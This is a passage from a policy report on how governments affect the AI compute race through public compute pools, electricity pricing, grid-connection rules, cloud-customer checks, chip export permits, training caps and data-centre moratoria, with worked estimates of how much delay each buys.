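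The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points in the contest. Small differences elsewhere could easily cancel that, since the gap between best and worst was 2.4 points in the experts' scores and 5 in the users' scores. The ministry said that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. Giving weight to these qualities is defensible for a government that wants industry to use the models, but it fits badly with a target defined by the performance of the world's best systems.

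A contest like this is a small race that the state runs itself. Each team's prize depends on its score relative to its rivals', so every team has a reason to put compute into whatever earns points. During the August round, some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The same incentive could favour safety if safety tests counted for many points. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but safety was not one of the three main categories in August.

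The results so far are mixed. Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, said in August that the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage. In October he said that it had widened since April, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The statements may both be true, since they start from different dates, but they show how hard it is to run a programme to catch up with models that keep improving. Ryu also argues that a year earlier few Korean companies were trying to build their own models at all, and the contest looks successful on the narrower aim of getting them to try. All four models in the August round scored above 30 on the index, and the ministry said that Motif's ranked highest of any from outside the United States and China.

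The government now plans to continue the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, and to run a separate programme that will try to build a frontier model. The frontier programme will start in March 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The budget proposal allocates it 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), including 3.85 trillion for chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Critics ask how it differs from the contest, which already aimed at near-frontier performance. The ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale.

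Teams have had to plan around this uncertainty. When journalists asked about the confusion among participants, Ryu said the application guidelines had always allowed the government to change or suspend its support. That is correct, but a company that may lose its chips in six months will hesitate to start a year-long project.

### The pools beside one private data centre

A one-gigawatt data centre like the one Epoch AI costed holds about 480,000 chips of the B200's generation. The table compares public pools with that site. It counts an H100 as two fifths of a B200 and, generously, every Indian chip as an H100. It assumes that the Genesis credits last three years and are spent entirely on renting B300s, and that South Korea spends its frontier chip budget on a year's rent at the ministry's estimate.

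| Public pool | Approximate size | Share of one private site |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's yearly subsidy | 700 H100s | 0.06% |
| NAIRR pilot | 5,000 H100s | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI in the UK | 5,400 H100-class chips | 0.5% |
| South Korea's three teams | 3,000 B200s | 0.6% |
| Genesis Mission credits | 13,000 B300s | 3% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 mixed chips | 3% |
| South Korea's frontier programme (planned) | 48,000 B200s | 10% |
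| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 advanced chips | 21% |

Without the two planned projects, all the pools combined come to less than a tenth of one site. OpenAI alone expects to have more than ten times the power of such a site in 2027. These programmes give the leading developers little compute and take little away, so they have no visible direct effect on the speed of the race. OpenAI's pledge of $200 million to the Genesis Mission is 0.4 percent of what it planned to spend on compute in 2026.

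South Korea's frontier programme and the EU's gigafactories are the only entries that might support a serious competitor. But South Korea's entire budget for its programme is about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. The programme could produce a strong national model that follows the leaders at a distance. If it produced another developer in the race, it would probably increase the total risk, as new entrants do in the race models.

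Public compute could still speed up the race by helping researchers find new ideas. Academics first explored many of the concepts behind today's generative AI, as the radio programme Marketplace points out. If a university with 50 chips published a better training method, every leading developer could use it immediately. Nobody can predict how often this will happen, but a government that wants a slower race should count it as a drawback of funding open research on capabilities.

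If safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's $4.1 billion research compute bill in 2025, the share the company estimated for one week in 2026, its safety compute cost roughly $250 million. Renting 5,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 per hour costs about $103 million. NAIRR's pilot is thus tiny beside Anthropic's total compute, but about two fifths the size of what the company may have spent on safety compute. A public pool that reserved most of its hours for safety research could add substantially to the world's supply of such research, but the existing pools mostly serve general science.

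### Independent research and competition

The strongest argument for public compute is that companies may not want some research done. Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told Marketplace that AI companies might hold back findings that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer. Outsiders need their own compute to investigate such risks themselves. Her group trained models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons, because outsiders cannot fully inspect the leading commercial models.

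Few universities could do the same. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says that even the best-equipped typically have only a few hundred advanced chips. A few thousand chip-hours would let many of them run experiments they now have to skip. But even a researcher with 1,000 chips, who can study an open model thoroughly, may learn little about a closed one unless its developer grants access.

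Supporters also hope that public compute will reduce concentration in the AI industry, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most Indian applicants want cheap chips to adapt an existing model or run inference, so they still depend on whoever built the model. A voucher for Amazon's cloud also brings Amazon another customer. Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the main donors to the Genesis Mission, and scientists who build their software around a donor's products may find it hard to switch. Davies and Vipra therefore recommend that governments keep industry lobbying out of their compute strategies and combine public compute with other measures against concentration.

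### Why chips alone disappoint

A programme can buy plenty of chips and still provide little useful compute. Singh's interviews include several examples from India. Leases end after seven days, which is a risk for a firm in the middle of fine-tuning a model. Prices can change after a start-up has promised its own customers a fixed price. AIRAWAT, the country's supercomputing infrastructure for AI, has suffered outages. Subbarao calls building compute "the easy part" and says that the mission has not yet fully worked out how to run it reliably.

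Most US federal supercomputers are not well suited to the latest AI work, according to Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington whose open-model project works with NAIRR. She expects the government will need new machines as well as subsidies for commercial providers.

Other shortages appear once chips are available. Subbarao notes that only a small part of India's budget goes to data. "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus", he told Singh, referring to text in Indian languages. He also sees a shortage of researchers who can design new kinds of model. If he is right, India would gain more from spending the next ₹100 crore on data and salaries than on more chips.

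Public programmes also buy from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Europe's new supercomputers and India's vouchers add to demand for already scarce chips. US export controls limit what China's network can offer, however well the state organises it. A country that builds a public cluster to be independent still needs foreign permission to buy the next generation of chips.

It is harder to judge whether public compute produces good research. NSF reports more than 800 NAIRR projects and thousands of users, which shows demand but not what they achieved or whether they would have found compute elsewhere. The Genesis Mission could provide better evidence because it drew more than 5,000 applications, so many rejected teams must have scored almost as well as the weakest winners. If the Department of Energy tracked both groups for three years and compared their publications, software and later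 funding, it could estimate what its support had added. It would also need to record how many of their hours teams used, since unused credits cost the donor nothing and produce no research.

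## Using electricity prices and grid connections

Every data centre needs power, so electricity policy can affect the leading developers in a way that small public clusters do not. Governments have used power prices and grid connections to attract data centres, protect other customers or favour local chips, but none of the measures below was aimed at AI safety.

### What cheaper power buys

Suppose that a chip and its share of the servers, cooling and building draw 1.4 kilowatts, a plausible figure for an H100, and that power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

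**1.4 kW × $0.08 = $0.112 per chip-hour**

Halving the electricity tariff saves 5.6 cents per hour, or 2.4 percent of the March 2026 rent of $2.35. Developers in the plain contest spend the same total whatever the price of compute, so each would buy about 2.4 percent more compute. If performance grows with the square root of compute, performance would rise by about 1.2 percent. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so it rises by 2.4 percent in about six days.

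Newer chips draw more power but rent for much more, so electricity is an even smaller share of what their users pay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips initially earns nearly $200 million a month. Such a site holds about 48,000 chips, so it earns roughly $5.70 per chip-hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for about 17 cents of that, or 3 percent.

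These calculations assume that the data centre's owner passes on the whole saving, which is unlikely during a shortage. A surcharge is just as weak, because doubling the tariff would add about 5 percent to the price of an H100-hour even if the developer paid all of it. Price changes of a few percent would also have little effect on safety.

Electricity prices could matter more in a market where customers would pay less for extra capability. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer that chooses how capable a system to build, where energy use rises at least in proportion to capability. Suppose doubling capability takes four times the energy. If customers would pay five times as much for the better system, energy costs take up a shrinking share of revenue as the developer scales up. The developer then aims for the most capable system, even if the extra power has to come from fossil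 fuels. If customers would pay only three times as much, energy costs take up a growing share of revenue and limit how capable a system the developer builds.

Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's frontier. In their model, competition cuts developers' margins and so makes them more sensitive to energy costs, but this effect is too weak to hold them back when the market is strong enough. A power surcharge would therefore have the least effect during a boom, when a government is most likely to want to slow developers.

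### Why a connection matters more

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated its value at about $10 billion over a twelve-year life. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
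| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

An owner would therefore rather pay double for power than wait a year for it. The model relies mostly on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the amounts.

The owner's loss also understates the effect on speed. Opening a year late costs the owner only about 5.5 percent of the site's value, because most of the revenue is only delayed. But it removes all of the site's compute for that year, about 420 million chip-hours. Halving the tariff would save the site about $35 million a year, enough to rent about 6 million chip-hours, or a little over five days of the site's output.

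A late grid connection reduces the world's compute if there are too few powered sites for the available chips, because some chips then sit unused. If chips are scarcer than sites, the delay mostly changes where they run. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a developer may be able to send them elsewhere if a site is late. Both chips and powered sites were scarce in 2026, so a delay probably reduces total compute somewhat and also moves some of it to other sites.

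If a shortage of grid connections limited every leading developer equally, it would affect safety much as a higher compute price does, because each developer would ration its chip-hours as if they cost more. The result would again depend on the safety tax. Actual queues limit developers less equally, because those with running sites keep them while those still waiting fall behind.

### China's discounts for local chips

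In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese local governments had increased subsidies that cut some large data centres' power bills by up to half. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) relayed the report and named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies the local governments wanted to help. These companies' electricity costs had risen after Beijing banned purchases of Nvidia's AI chips.

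The discount applies only to data centres that use Chinese chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer it, and it lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. The switch to Chinese chips reportedly raised data centres' power use by 30 to 50 percent. If a company uses 30 to 50 percent more electricity for the same work at half the price, its bill falls by 25 to 35 percent instead of 50. Part of the subsidy therefore offsets the chips' lower efficiency.

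The purpose was to favour local chips and soften the cost of the ban. It probably did little for speed, since cheap power does not make a slower chip faster. The provinces may have had more influence on where companies build. In Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, a China Mobile manager puts the electricity price for computing centres at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia and 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai. For a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, moving from either city's area to Inner Mongolia saves about 9 US cents per hour, which is more than it would save if an American electricity tariff were halved.

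China has connection problems too. BloombergNEF found that in some regions connecting a data centre can take longer than building it, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Large projects also need central government approval before construction starts, a rule meant to prevent speculative and duplicate investment.

### Britain's growth zones and its queue

Britain uses both electricity prices and grid connections, with the stated aim of speeding up AI construction at home. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promises data centres in chosen areas an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, starting in April 2027. More demand in these places would help the grid, for instance by using Scottish wind power that the network cannot carry south. The government says other customers will not pay for the discount.

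A 500-megawatt site would save up to £80 million a year, or about three days' income at the American revenue estimate. According to the same policy paper, its measures together will shorten the wait for power by up to five years, mainly through priority for grid capacity and help with connections. If the wait falls by even one year, that will matter far more to a developer than the discount.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, attributes about 73 gigawatts of Britain's grid-connection queue to some 315 data-centre schemes, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Britain's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 gigawatts, and its existing data centres have about 2 gigawatts of capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s.

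Many of the queued projects are speculative, so Ofgem has proposed a refundable deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. IBTimes UK's *UK Data Centres Could Pay Hundreds of Millions for Power Connections* quotes an Ofgem director saying that consumers should not bear the risks of speculative projects. A genuine 100-megawatt project would put up £24 million to £71 million and get it back. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, tying up that money for three years would cost the developer £7 million to £21 million, which is small compared with the revenue of a working site. A speculator with no customer would risk losing the whole deposit. The deposit is meant to protect consumers, but it could also help serious developers connect sooner by removing other projects from the queue.

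In October 2026 the government went further with HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. It offers extra help to "strategic" sites that pass five tests covering energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. Ministers will reserve grid capacity for these sites and give them capacity that other projects release. Ministers may also arrange transfers of existing contracts for connections before 2030, though The Legal 500 notes that they have not explained whether the current holders must consent or would receive compensation.

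The security test covers matters such as cyber defences and secure compute for public services, but not how a developer makes its models safe. When capacity is short, moving one site forward moves others back, so the Covenant may change who gets power before 2030 more than it changes the total supply.

Growth zones may accelerate data centre development less than promised. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes findings by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, whose report the pseudonymous writer advised on. Local authorities had approved ten large data centres in the North East six months before the government declared a growth zone there, and nobody had plans for additional ones. The advertised £20 billion was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and no investor had committed the money. A fair test of a growth zone would count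 only the capacity that opens sooner because of it.

### The Texas pause

Texas has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States, and its measures were mainly meant to protect other customers. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, sets terms for new users of 75 megawatts or more. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), they must disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, make financial commitments and show that they control a site before the grid operator, ERCOT, will study their project. They must also help pay for their grid connections, and most new large users will lose power first if ERCOT has to cut off customers.

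The law has not yet visibly shortened the queue. Requests had reached 474 gigawatts by July 2026, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the requested capacity. At 480,000 chips per gigawatt, those data centres would need some 200 million chips, so developers cannot have meant to build them all soon. The size of the queue is not a fair test of the law, because regulators had finished only two of the five sets of rules that implement it.

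Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdraws from the grid connection queue would get back only 20 percent of its remaining deposit. This would discourage speculators from joining the queue, but it would also give those already in it a reason to stay. Regulators may therefore allow larger refunds.

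On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and paused new connections until it was complete. In a letter quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), he gave his reasons as affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of how much power each large project could receive. On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

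The permit pause lasted about two months. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the state's environmental agency restarted its reviews in November, after Abbott's office said ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects and planned to report its findings on 10 December. SpaceX soon received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

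Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Lenders and developers now have to plan for a second pause of unknown length.

The August pause has probably not slowed the race so far. It did not affect data centres that were already operating, and a large American site typically takes about two years to go from approval to running chips. Most of the compute that the pause delayed would have come online around 2028. A long moratorium could have a larger effect, but it would also protect the position of developers whose Texas sites are already connected.

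### Ways round a pause

A developer that cannot get a grid connection can generate its own power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that on-site generation, usually from gas turbines, can get a site running a year or more sooner. xAI uses about 460 megawatts of turbines at its Colossus data centre in Tennessee. OpenAI relied partly on gas at its site in Abilene, Texas, and switched on the first 147 megawatts there within thirteen months.

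On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but supply is a bigger obstacle than price. Even if turbines cost twice as much, the owner of a 100-megawatt site would lose slightly less than by opening three months late. Large turbines can take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. Generating enough power for a site of several gigawatts is also difficult, so most operators plan to use on-site power only until they can connect to the grid.

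IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that the Texas pause on connections exempted sites with their own generators. About 50 Texas counties outside the ERCOT grid may also have escaped it. Abbott's later order on environmental permits closed part of this gap, because gas turbines need air permits from the agency he instructed. But campaigners found that the agency was still approving some construction permits in October. A government that wants a connection pause to limit compute has to cover on-site generation from the start.

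Developers can also pay for access to an existing grid connection. In November 2026 Brookfield and the Qatar Investment Authority agreed to invest £2.5 billion in a data centre at the Drax power station in northern England. EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) reports that the data centre's first phase could draw up to 100 megawatts through the station's existing connection by early 2028, while other projects may wait into the 2030s for a connection. The German company RWE recently gained €225 million by selling a British data-centre development. When a government lets connections become scarce without charging for them, much of their value goes to whoever already holds one.

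The remaining option is to build elsewhere. Developers can easily avoid a pause in one American state this way, unless its neighbours follow. New York began its own year-long pause in July 2026. A national delay would be harder to escape, since the United States hosts about three quarters of the world's advanced AI compute and other countries could not replace that quickly. But it would still give developers reason to build new projects abroad. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking of ten countries by the value of a new data centre, an extra year's delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking leaves out the recent war with Iran, so the Emirates' place is less secure than it appears.

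## Limiting who may use compute, and how much

A pause on grid connections limits compute indirectly, and a developer with its own gas turbines may avoid it. A government can also decide directly who may rent or buy chips, how large a training run may be, or whether anyone may build another data centre.

### When a limit beats a price

A government that taxes compute has to predict how developers will respond, and it may be badly wrong. In the plain contest, three developers competing for a $90 billion prize buy a total of 15 billion chip-hours at $4 each. A government that wants that total might therefore set a tax that brings the price to $4. But if the developers expect a prize of $180 billion, they will buy 30 billion chip-hours, twice the target. A cap of 15 billion chip-hours would keep the total at the target in both cases.

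The cap can be a mistake too. With the larger prize, developers would pay about $8 for another chip-hour, so the cap rules out uses worth far more than the government assumed. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) how to tell which mistake costs more. Applied to compute, his argument compares two rates. One, b, is how quickly the value of another chip-hour to developers falls as they use more. The other, h, is how quickly the harm from another chip-hour rises. If both rates are constant and the government is unsure only how much developers value compute, then:

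**expected loss from a tax ÷ expected loss from a cap = (h ÷ b)²**

Suppose each extra billion chip-hours lowers the value of the next chip-hour by 20 cents and raises its harm by 60 cents. The tax's errors then cost nine times as much as the cap's. Swapping the two figures makes the cap's errors cost nine times as much as the tax's. The government should fix the amount of compute when harm per chip-hour climbs steeply, because exceeding the right amount then does great harm. If harm per chip-hour is nearly constant, the government knows the right price and can leave the amount to developers, who know better what compute is worth to them.

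Uncertainty about the harm itself favours neither a fixed tax nor a fixed cap, because neither adjusts to it. The exception is when the harm and the value of compute to developers rise unexpectedly together. A breakthrough that makes compute more valuable to developers probably also makes their models more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then buy more compute just when it does the most harm, which strengthens the case for a cap.

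This case is weaker in practice than it looks. Nobody has measured how harm rises with chip-hours, so the claim that it rises steeply is a judgement. A cap works only if the government can enforce it and compute use remains a good guide to the danger. If officials hand out shares that developers cannot trade, compute may go to those who use it badly. Weitzman's argument concerns how to hit a target and doesn't show that the target is safe. The effect of a cap on safety, like that of a higher price, still depends on the safety tax.

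### What cloud providers can see

Limits on rented compute depend on the firms that rent it out. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what these firms know about their customers, partly by interviewing six of the firms.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, location | Yes | Often |
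| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but work slows down |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | Partly, but work slows down |
| Code, data and the model itself | No, by design | – |

The billing record alone is enough to calculate the maximum size of a training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them can perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The real figure would be perhaps 3 × 10²⁵, because chips rarely run at full capacity. If the customer ran several jobs, none of them can have exceeded the total.

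It is harder to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. In 2024, a large training run typically used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little to the outside. Programs that classify work from these signs have reached 95 percent accuracy in research, but Heim and colleagues warn that the tests used tidier data than a real provider would have.

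Even screening that is 95 percent accurate may not be good enough. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are unreported training runs. A program that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly would catch nine or ten of the runs, but would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A determined customer could also split a run among several providers, much as money launderers split payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

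Providers cannot currently check which data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, unless they read the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

### Identity checks and their gaps

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that firms renting out large amounts of compute should have to verify who their customers are, as banks do. Providers would also keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse service to some of them. Rented compute is easier to control than sold chips because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip once a buyer has it.

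In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the companies would also have to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal has not been enacted, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. It would have implemented two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025.

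In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from reporting such customer details to the government without a subpoena or similar legal process. American customers would also have to show documents, since a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without checking everyone.

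Even if a rule of this kind were finished, the government would learn nothing from it about a training run by OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covers only foreign customers. Extending it to American customers would still miss most computing by Google DeepMind and Meta. They mostly use their own companies' chips, so no outside provider keeps a record of that use or can refuse them service. A limit on rented compute would therefore restrict the leading developers that rent chips and give an advantage to those that own them.

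Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a company that supplies its own compute as a provider. That is sensible, but the company would be reporting on itself, so the government would need inspectors or independent meters to check its figures. Anthropic presents a different problem because it rents compute from Google, so a direct rival would be responsible for checking its work.

### Refusing service to Chinese companies

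The United States went beyond identity checks on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence when advanced American chips go to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company access to a "significant volume" of compute. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

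The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Running that many chips for 90 days gives 1.6 million chip-hours, under a tenth of the total for the 10,000-chip training run at the start of this report. But the limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese firm could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten separate data centres without a licence. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for a single training run but adequate for serving customers.

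The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rules already banned them.

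The rule targets foreign rivals and sets no limit on how much compute the leading American developers may use. Even its licence requirement for chips shipped to South-east Asia or Brazil exempts American-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Permits and priority for buying chips

A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, needs approval from two governments. Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, subject to case-by-case licences and a 25 percent charge. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 chips for Chinese companies, made up of H200s and a comparable AMD chip, out of applications for more than 3.4 million, according to Dhar, in *议员披露：Nvidia 获准向与中国军方及 Megaspeed 关联公司出售芯片*. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, put Tencent's share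 at 150,000.

Beijing was more restrictive. According to analysts interviewed for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while promoting Chinese chips. In August it approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Beijing approved only small purchases in the end, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China.

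Permits can therefore restrict a significant amount of compute. The 800,000 chips equal nearly half of OpenAI's compute if each counts as one H100, and most of them apparently never reached mainland China. When a buyer needs permits from two governments, the stricter one sets the limit.

Officials who run a permit system also have to know who the buyer is. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that New Matrix, a company that passed the American review, was registered at an empty building near Beijing. Analysts suspect it is a front for a restricted firm.

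Buyers also switch to whatever chips they can still get. RTTNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the three companies have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for running models. Nvidia may be able to fill only 5 to 10 percent of such orders. Part of the total could be padding, since buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order ten times what they need.

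Trump's approval of H200 sales also depended on a sufficient supply of the chips in the United States, which in effect created a simple priority queue with American buyers first. Such a queue changes who gets chips but not how many exist, and it has no effect if there are enough for everyone. A queue that put one American developer ahead of another would affect the race much as a discount for the favoured developer would, but no government appears to run one. For now, suppliers decide which of the leading developers gets chips first.

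Congress may tighten the permit rules for chip exports. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) describes one bill that would write the chip controls into law and another that would require exported chips to report their location. A House committee has passed both, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes versions of them. The administration has been less consistent. In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for chip exports to every country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

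### Caps on large training runs

A cap on the size of training runs would restrict developers of the most capable models but not ordinary users. No country appears to have enacted one. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ operations, but it does not prohibit those runs.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what an enforceable cap would involve. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that makes the cap easier to get around, and let rival states check their compliance. Developers could keep using existing models.

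Sastry and colleagues discuss building part of the limit into the hardware by restricting how chips connect to one another, so that nobody can assemble a very large cluster. This would reduce the need for constant monitoring but would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

A cap on the compute used in a single training run does not limit a developer's total compute. A developer barred from training a larger model can use its spare chips for experiments, for many smaller runs or for running existing models for longer on each answer. Some of that work would improve algorithms, which would make models trained later under the cap more capable.

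### Halts on construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill would also restrict chip exports to countries without similar safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026).

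The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at the time. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not help hand the lead in AI to China. The industry warned of lost jobs and tax revenue.

The bill's prospects have since improved, though passage remains unlikely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 17 November several House Democrats called for the bill's passage. If this Congress doesn't pass it before the new one meets in January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed the bill, the president could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

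The halt would end once Congress passes a safety law, so companies that need new sites would gain from a quick law, while those that already have plenty would gain from a long delay. The bill's supporters also disagree about what the law should cover, since many of them care most about electricity bills, water or jobs. Congress could end the halt with a law that does little about the most dangerous models.

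### How much delay a limit buys

In the discussion of prices, halving the compute for capability research delayed the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. Gan's formula for the length of that period shows why, and what deeper cuts would do. It assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every twelve. If the period normally lasts 18 months and developers may use only a fraction f of their usual research compute, its new length T in months satisfies:

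**2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ √f**

Halving research compute makes f 0.5. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.83 ÷ 0.707, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months, 4.1 more than before.

The delay is short for two reasons. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with half its usual compute still works at 71 percent of its usual speed. Compute also doubles every six months, so the developer's compute stays six months behind what it would have been. The delay therefore cannot exceed six months, and the research done during the first six months reduces it to 4.1 months.

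The same assumptions also show what happens if compute simply stops growing, as it might after a construction halt.

| Limit | Length of takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | – |
| Research compute halved | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Research compute cut to a quarter | 26.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Research compute cut to a tenth | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |
| Compute stops growing after 12 months | 19.2 months | 1.2 months |
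| Compute stops growing after 6 months | 23.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Compute stops growing at the start | 31.7 months | 13.7 months |

Stopping compute growth at the start of the takeoff period delays the end more than three times as much as halving research compute. But a large American site takes about two years to get from approval to running chips, so a halt on new approvals would have to begin two years before the takeoff period to have this effect. A halt that began only one year before would delay the end by about five weeks, and one that began at the same time as the takeoff period would not delay it at all. Even an early halt might cause a shorter delay than the table shows, because owners can replace old chips with better ones at existing sites.

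Gan's figures imply that halving every developer's research compute would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to roughly 66 percent. This estimate interpolates between results for different research shares. It also assumes that safety research continues as before, because safety learning in the model depends on its share of compute rather than the amount. A cap on all compute might also slow safety research, which would reduce the benefit.

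### How limits lose their force

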